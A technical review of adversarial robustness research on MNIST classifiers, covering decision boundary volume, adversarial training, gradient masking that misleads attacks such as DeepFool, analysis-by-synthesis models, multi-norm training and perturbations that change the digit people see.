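In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (March 2026), Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko measured the amount of boundary in a region instead of the distance to it. They drew 100,000 random points and computed the share within a small distance ε of the boundary. The region within ε of the boundary is a thin layer covering both sides, with a volume of about 2ε times the boundary's area. For a fixed ε, a larger share therefore means more boundary in the region.

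One of their regions contains every point within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.2 of a training image. Another surrounds boundary points on the lines between training images of different classes. They trained convolutional networks on MNIST with different dropout rates. With the Adam optimiser, the amount of boundary near the training images was lowest at a dropout rate of 0.3, and test accuracy peaked at about 0.4. The amount of boundary between the classes generally rose with dropout.

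Burfitt and colleagues test whether a point is within ε of the boundary by applying a single step of the fast gradient sign method. If the label doesn't change, they count the point as farther away, although a step in another direction might have changed it. The measured share of points within ε is therefore a lower bound, apart from sampling error. The step also becomes less accurate with distance, which restricts the method to thin layers around the boundary. For MNIST, ε was between 0.0003 and 0.003, far below the ℓ∞ distances of about 0.1 at which attacks usually fool ordinary networks. Far from the training data, many gradients were so small that they rounded to zero, and Burfitt and colleagues recommend a different attack there.

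They measure ε in ℓ∞, but the relation between volume and area uses ℓ2. They justify this with a theorem that the ℓ2 distance to a random plane is about 0.8 times the ℓ∞ distance in high dimensions. That can't be right, because a perturbation's ℓ2 norm is never smaller than its largest pixel change. The linear formulas give a ratio of ‖v‖₁/‖v‖₂, which is about 22 for a random plane in 784 dimensions. This ratio varies little between random planes, so their argument that the norm only rescales the result still holds with the corrected ratio. But the ratio can differ between real networks, as it does between the linear examples (28 and 10), and comparing their boundary areas is then less reliable.

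Random sampling also makes the measure insensitive to the boundary that attacks find. Changing each pixel by a random amount of up to 0.2 moves an image only about 0.12 towards a flat boundary, so if the boundary is 1.41 away, virtually none of the sampled points come near it. The boundary counted near the training images must mostly be where digits are unusually close to it, or where it curves towards the image.

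## Does robust training move the boundary or hide it?

Robust training can move the boundary or hide it, and one well-known MNIST network shows both effects. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3 gave this network a median ℓ∞ distance of about 0.34, compared with 0.08 for an ordinary network. In ℓ2, the same training barely moved the boundary but removed the gradients that many attacks need to find it. DeepFool gave a median ℓ2 distance of 9.0, while an attack that uses only the predicted label gave 1.4.

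### Training against the worst perturbation

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L on the training images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced each image's loss with the highest loss that an allowed perturbation can cause:

minimise over θ the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

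In each training step, an attack first searches, with the weights fixed, for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The optimiser then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image x + δ. Danskin's theorem justifies this update under smoothness conditions, because the loss gradient at the worst perturbation then gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. ReLU networks don't meet these conditions, and an attack such as projected gradient descent (PGD) finds only local maxima. If the attack misses the worst perturbation, training lowers only the loss that the attack can find.

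Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD comes close enough. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few images, and the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. Training against the one-step fast gradient sign method was not enough at large ε. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way classified 90.9% of images correctly under the one-step attack and none under PGD. Network size also matters. A very small MNIST network trained against PGD predicted the same digit for every image.

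Their main MNIST network has two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer. They trained it at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps of 0.01 from a random start. Its accuracy at that size was:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| Fast gradient sign | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 1 start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 1 start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
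| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 40 steps | 94.0% |
| PGD transferred from a second copy, 100 steps, 20 starts | 95.7% |

With ordinary training, the same architecture had 99.2% accuracy on unmodified images and 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method.

More steps and restarts lowered the robust accuracy by about four points, so a single 40-step run overstated it. Later attacks lowered it only slightly further, to 88.79% in 2018. On a much smaller network, an exact solver found that adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary 4.2-fold, which confirms that such training can move the boundary. The ℓ∞ improvement therefore appears genuine.

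### Thresholds in the first layer

Mądry and colleagues inspected the trained weights and found that the first layer uses only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter merely rescales the image. With the added constant and the ReLU, it computes ReLU(αx − β) for each pixel x, which stays at zero until the pixel passes a threshold. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, give the approximate filters for one version of the network:

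0.6·ReLU(x − 0.3), 1.34·ReLU(x − 0.3) and 0.86·ReLU(x − 0.7).

An ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, where all three filters still output zero. It can lower a white pixel to 0.7, where the first two filters still give 57% of their original output. In an ordinary network, tiny changes to hundreds of background pixels can add up to enough to overcome the logit margin, but the thresholds remove almost all of this combined effect. This works on MNIST because most pixels are close to 0 or 1.

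The ℓ2 and ℓ0 norms don't limit each pixel separately. A perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 1.41 can turn two black pixels white, which takes them past both thresholds. Changing every pixel by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 norm of 8.4, but the thresholds remove the effect on the black background. Training at ℓ∞ 0.3 uses only perturbations that are small at every pixel, so it doesn't make the later layers robust to large changes in a few pixels.

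Mądry and colleagues also tried to build these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training. PGD fooled these networks on every test image, so the thresholds alone don't explain the robustness.

### One generative model per digit

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argued in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* that the Mądry network remains vulnerable to ℓ2 and ℓ0 perturbations, confidently classifies unrecognisable images as digits, does little better than a network that rounds each pixel to black or white, and has adversarial perturbations that make little sense to people.

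How the Mądry network compares with the rounding network depends on the measure. Both have a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.34, but at ε = 0.3 the Mądry network still classifies 88% of the images correctly, compared with 64% for the rounding network. Tramèr and Boneh consider it somewhat unfair to call the Mądry network overfitted to ℓ∞, since it does what it was trained to do.

Schott and colleagues proposed a classifier called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS). It contains ten variational autoencoders, one per digit. Each includes a generator G, which turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into an image of its digit. To classify an image x, ABS searches for the code with which each generator best reproduces it. The score for digit c is, up to a constant,

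max over z of −‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − (a penalty for unusual codes),

where σ is a fixed width. The digit with the highest score wins. For each digit, the search tries 8,000 random codes and improves the best one with 50 gradient steps. Because every score depends on how well a generator can draw the image, an image that resembles no digit scores badly everywhere, and ABS then gives all ten digits similar probabilities.

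This design also gives an approximate lower bound on the ℓ2 distance to the boundary. Let a be the distance from x to its reconstruction by the correct generator, and d the distance from x to the closest image that any wrong generator can produce. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r. Without the penalty on codes, the answer can't change while r is below (d − a)/2. With the penalty included, the mean bound was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for a version that rounds its pixels. The bound is valid only if the search finds the closest image for every wrong digit, because missing one can make d too large.

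The table gives median distances for ABS and five other classifiers. Figures in brackets come from attacks that estimate gradients by changing pixels and observing the output. ∞ means the attack failed on at least half of the images, and a dash means there is no result.

| Norm and attack | Ordinary | Rounded pixels | Nearest neighbour | Mądry | ABS, rounded | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, transferred | 1.1 | 1.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
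| ℓ2, Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 3.4 | ∞ | 5.4 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| ℓ2, Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 1.4 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| ℓ2, Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 | 4.8 |
| ℓ2, one gradient step | 1.4 (1.4) | 1.4 (2.8) | – (3.7) | ∞ (∞) | – (1.9) | – (3.5) |
| ℓ2, DeepFool | 1.2 (1.3) | 1.0 (0.9) | – (1.6) | 9.0 (5.1) | – (1.4) | – (2.4) |
| ℓ2, PGD | 1.1 (1.1) | 1.0 (∞) | – (1.7) | 4.8 (3.4) | – (1.6) | – (3.1) |
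| ℓ2, Latent Descent | – | – | – | – | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| **ℓ2, best for each image** | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| ℓ∞, transferred | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| ℓ∞, fast gradient sign | 0.10 (0.10) | 0.43 (0.42) | – (0.38) | 0.45 (0.47) | – (0.49) | – (0.27) |
| ℓ∞, DeepFool | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.38 (0.37) | – (0.21) | 0.42 (0.53) | – (0.46) | – (0.27) |
| ℓ∞, PGD | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.36 (∞) | – (0.25) | 0.36 (0.46) | – (0.49) | – (0.25) |
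| ℓ∞, PGD with momentum | 0.08 (0.09) | 0.37 (∞) | – (0.19) | 0.34 (0.36) | – (0.46) | – (0.26) |
| **ℓ∞, best for each image** | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| ℓ0, salt-and-pepper noise | 44 | 44 | 161 | 13.5 | 158.5 | 182.5 |
| ℓ0, Pointwise Attack | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 36.5 | 22 |
| **ℓ0, best for each image** | 9 | 11 | 10 | 4 | 36 | 22 |

The Pointwise Attack adds black and white dots until the label changes, then restores as many pixels as it can. Latent Descent targets ABS specifically, moving the image in small steps towards the best reconstruction by another class's generator.

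ABS has the largest ℓ2 distance, and its rounded version has the largest ℓ∞ and ℓ0 distances. These distances are upper bounds, and Schott and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may have an unfair advantage because attacks can't compute its gradients directly. Both versions have 99.0% accuracy on unmodified digits.

Rounding pixels improves robustness in ℓ∞ but not in ℓ2. A perturbation that raises three black pixels to the rounding threshold of 0.5 has an ℓ2 norm of only 0.87, and the network then rounds all three to white. That is close to the rounding network's median minimal perturbation of 0.9, compared with 1.1 for the ordinary network.

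### How DeepFool reported 9.0

A two-pixel example reproduces the Mądry network's behaviour. Let the logit margin be

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.5 − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) − 0.1·x₂,

and let the image be black, (0, 0). The first pixel has no effect until it passes 0.3, so the gradient is (0, −0.1). DeepFool changes only x₂ and needs a step of 0.5/0.1 = 5, far outside the pixel range. Clipping x₂ to 1 leaves a margin of 0.4, and the gradient still doesn't involve x₁. But brightening x₁ to 0.55 is enough to change the label. The true ℓ2 distance is 0.549, about a ninth of DeepFool's estimate.

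The example is still robust in ℓ∞, with a distance of 0.524, and raising both pixels by 0.3 removes only 0.03 of the margin. The same threshold that protects the image in ℓ∞ therefore hides a nearby boundary in another norm.

Mądry and colleagues measured the real network's ℓ2 robustness with PGD and reported fairly good accuracy even at a perturbation size of 4.5. Schott and colleagues read a median distance above 5 from that accuracy curve. When they ran DeepFool themselves, they got a median of 9.0, which is close to the norm of a typical MNIST image. The Boundary Attack, which needs no gradients, gave a median of 1.4. At an ℓ2 size of 1.5, the network's robust accuracy was 91% against DeepFool, 37% against the Boundary Attack and 35% against all their attacks combined.

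Tramèr and Boneh trained their own network at ℓ∞ 0.3 and saw the same pattern. They plotted the loss for individual digits over a plane containing one direction from PGD and one from a gradient-free attack. The loss looked like a staircase, with a sharp rise in the direction that PGD had missed. An earlier explanation was that adversarial training makes gradients smaller overall, but they objected that this doesn't explain why PGD works well on the same network in ℓ∞. The thresholds explain PGD's success there, because an ℓ∞ attack of size 0.3 hardly ever crosses one.

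Gradients that are missing at the original digit may still exist at the decision boundary. The Brendel–Bethge attack, which follows the boundary, reached a median perturbation size of 1.15 on what appears to be the same network.

### Other misleading gradients and how to detect them

Saturated probabilities, as in defensive distillation, and rounding steps can also make gradients vanish. To attack the rounding network, Schott and colleagues treated the slope of its rounding steps as 1 in the backward pass. DeepFool then found a median perturbation of 1.0, compared with 3.3 for the Boundary Attack, so a label-only attack is not always the stronger test.

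Some defences shuffle or randomise pixels or hidden units, so the gradient for the same image can differ between runs, and a step based on one random draw may fail on the next. An attacker can average the gradients over many draws. An evaluator should classify the final image repeatedly, because a single misclassification may be due to chance.

Several comparisons can expose a failing gradient attack:

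- **More steps and restarts should change the result very little.** Extra computation lowered the Mądry network's ℓ∞ accuracy by about four points. But restarts may not expose thresholds in ℓ2. A random perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 2 changes each pixel by only about 0.07, so it rarely pushes a black pixel past 0.3.
- **A label-only attack should not do much better than one with gradients.** On the ordinary network, the Boundary Attack found a median ℓ2 distance of 1.2 and PGD found 1.1. On the Mądry network, the figures were 1.4 and 4.8. Even Gaussian noise, at 5.4, did better than DeepFool.
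- **Perturbations from another network should do worse than a direct attack.** This holds for the Mądry network in ℓ∞, where the transferred attack needed 0.39 and the best direct one 0.34. In ℓ2, transferred perturbations reached 3.7, less than PGD's 4.8.
- **A large enough ε should reduce accuracy to zero.** At an ℓ∞ size of 0.5, where every digit can become the same grey, no classifier can get more than about 11% of MNIST right. At 1, every image is reachable, and accuracy must be zero unless the classifier always gives the same answer.

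The last check doesn't require a second attack. Mądry and colleagues used it on an earlier paper that had tested only the fast gradient sign method and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which is impossible.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that a network is robust. An attack can reduce a network's accuracy to zero at a huge ε and still overestimate the distance to the boundary at smaller values of ε, and a label-only attack can also get stuck.

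### Training against several norms

Since training against one norm leaves the others open, Tramèr and Boneh trained MNIST networks against ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 perturbations together. For each training image, PGD-style attacks produced one perturbation per norm. The "average" strategy trained on all three, and the "maximum" strategy only on the one with the highest loss. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images, at sizes of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2:

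| Training | ℓ∞, all attacks | ℓ1, all attacks | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ2, Boundary Attack | ℓ2, all attacks | Any norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% | 11.0% | 31.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 14.0% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| Against ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 69.7% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| Against ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 81.7% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average | 76.7% | 53.9% | 77.7% | 64.6% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
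| All three, maximum | 71.7% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 59.7% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

The best combined network reached 52.4% accuracy against attacks in all three norms. A single network that matched the best specialist in each norm would reach 71.8% if its errors under the three norms fell on the same images.

Part of the shortfall comes from gradient masking. Under ℓ2 PGD, the network trained only against ℓ∞ scores 78.1%, compared with 74.7% for the one trained against ℓ2. Training that uses PGD to measure ℓ2 robustness therefore favors thresholds, which lower the measured loss without moving the boundary far. The combined networks also learned thresholds, but the network trained only against ℓ2 didn't, and the Boundary Attack gives no sign that its robustness is false.

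*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) suggests that random restarts could lower the combined networks' accuracies further, but Tramèr and Boneh report 40 restarts for their gradient attacks on MNIST.

Some conflict between norms may be unavoidable even without masking. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial two-class problem with one strong feature that usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features that are each slightly correlated with it. A small ℓ∞ perturbation can reverse all the weak features, while an ℓ1 perturbation of size 2 can reverse the strong one. Class +1 examples after the ℓ∞ perturbation have the same distribution as class −1 examples after the ℓ1 perturbation. No classifier can tell them apart, so every classifier's average accuracy under the two attacks is at most 50%. MNIST needn't share this structure, but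 the example shows that robustness in one norm can require different features from robustness in another.

### When the digit changes but the answer doesn't

Robust accuracy counts every changed answer as a mistake, which is reasonable only if the perturbed image still shows the same digit. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, studied the opposite failure, in which a person sees a new digit but the network keeps its old answer. This failure is easy to produce in a classifier that rounds pixels at 0.5. Faint strokes with pixel values just below 0.5 can make a 1 look like a 4 to a person, but rounding removes them, leaving the original 1.

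To produce such images automatically, they rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training images of other digits and chose the one closest to the original. For ℓ0, they grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some of the clusters, using a generative model to judge which result looked most like the new digit. The successful images differed from the originals in a median of 25 pixels. For ℓ∞, they moved every pixel's value towards its value in the other digit by at most 0.3.

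Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the experiment to an ℓ∞ size of 0.4 and added 50 test digits that one of the researchers had edited by hand. Forty people labelled the images:

| Images | Share that people saw as a new digit |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0% |
| ℓ0, automatic | 55% |
| ℓ∞ 0.3, automatic | 21% |
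| ℓ∞ 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| ℓ∞ 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The automatic counts depend on how much agreement the researchers required. The text of Jacobsen and colleagues' paper reports 48 changed images out of 100 for ℓ0 and 14 for ℓ∞ at 0.3, counting an image as changed only if at least 70% of people agreed on the new digit. The paper's table gives 55% and 21%, which may count every image for which a new digit was the most common answer.

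Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often different networks agreed with people on the images whose digit had changed:

| Network | ℓ0 | ℓ∞ 0.3 | ℓ∞ 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| ABS | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| ABS, rounded | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| PGD-trained, ℓ2 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

Every robust network agreed with people less often than the ordinary one did. However, the percentages for ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3 come from only about 21 images, and the ordinary network in the 2019 paper had agreed with people on none of its ℓ∞ images and 54% of its ℓ0 images. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence from a series of networks trained with ℓ∞ perturbations of sizes from 0 to 0.4. Agreement with people fell as the perturbation size used in training rose, and even networks trained at sizes below 0.1 agreed with people less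 often than an ordinary network did.

The clearest case is a network certified to classify at least 87% of test images correctly under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that size, it gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the hand-edited images, agreement was 12%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same even under perturbations that change the digit people see.

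Such a network can still have high ordinary accuracy because MNIST contains only a narrow range of clean, centred digits. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than 0.5, which helps to identify an 8 in MNIST even after perturbations of 0.4. A person wouldn't recognise an 8 that way, but training for large perturbations favours such features over the shape of the strokes. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained at large ε still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

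### Which ε makes sense

The human labels limit how robust a good MNIST classifier should be. If people see a different digit in 14% to 26% of images after some ℓ∞ change of 0.3, a classifier that always agrees with them can have a robust accuracy of at most 74% to 86% against changes of that size. The Mądry network's 89.3% is slightly above this range, although the range could be off by several points because it comes from samples of 50 and 100 images. At 0.4, the hand-edited images put the limit at about 12%, so a certified accuracy of 87% can't be desirable.

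These limits are much stricter than the one from class separation, which lets a classifier keep every training label under perturbations up to an ℓ∞ size of 0.368. But a person can recognise digits that aren't in the dataset, including ones that lie between two training images. This also weakens Risse and colleagues' argument, based on distances between images, that 0.3 is a reasonable expectation on MNIST.

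No single ε suits every digit. Jacobsen and colleagues found some pairs of digits easier to convert than others, and for ℓ∞ they always turned a 1 into a 7 or a 4. A distance measure that avoids this problem is hard to find. Tramèr and colleagues prove that a measure that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because a nearest-neighbour rule using that measure would make no mistakes.

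In October 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos applied their lower bound on classification error to 200 MNIST images, 50 each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. The bound counts only conflicts between images in the sample. It is zero on MNIST training images at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 0.3, even though people see a different digit in some images altered by that much.
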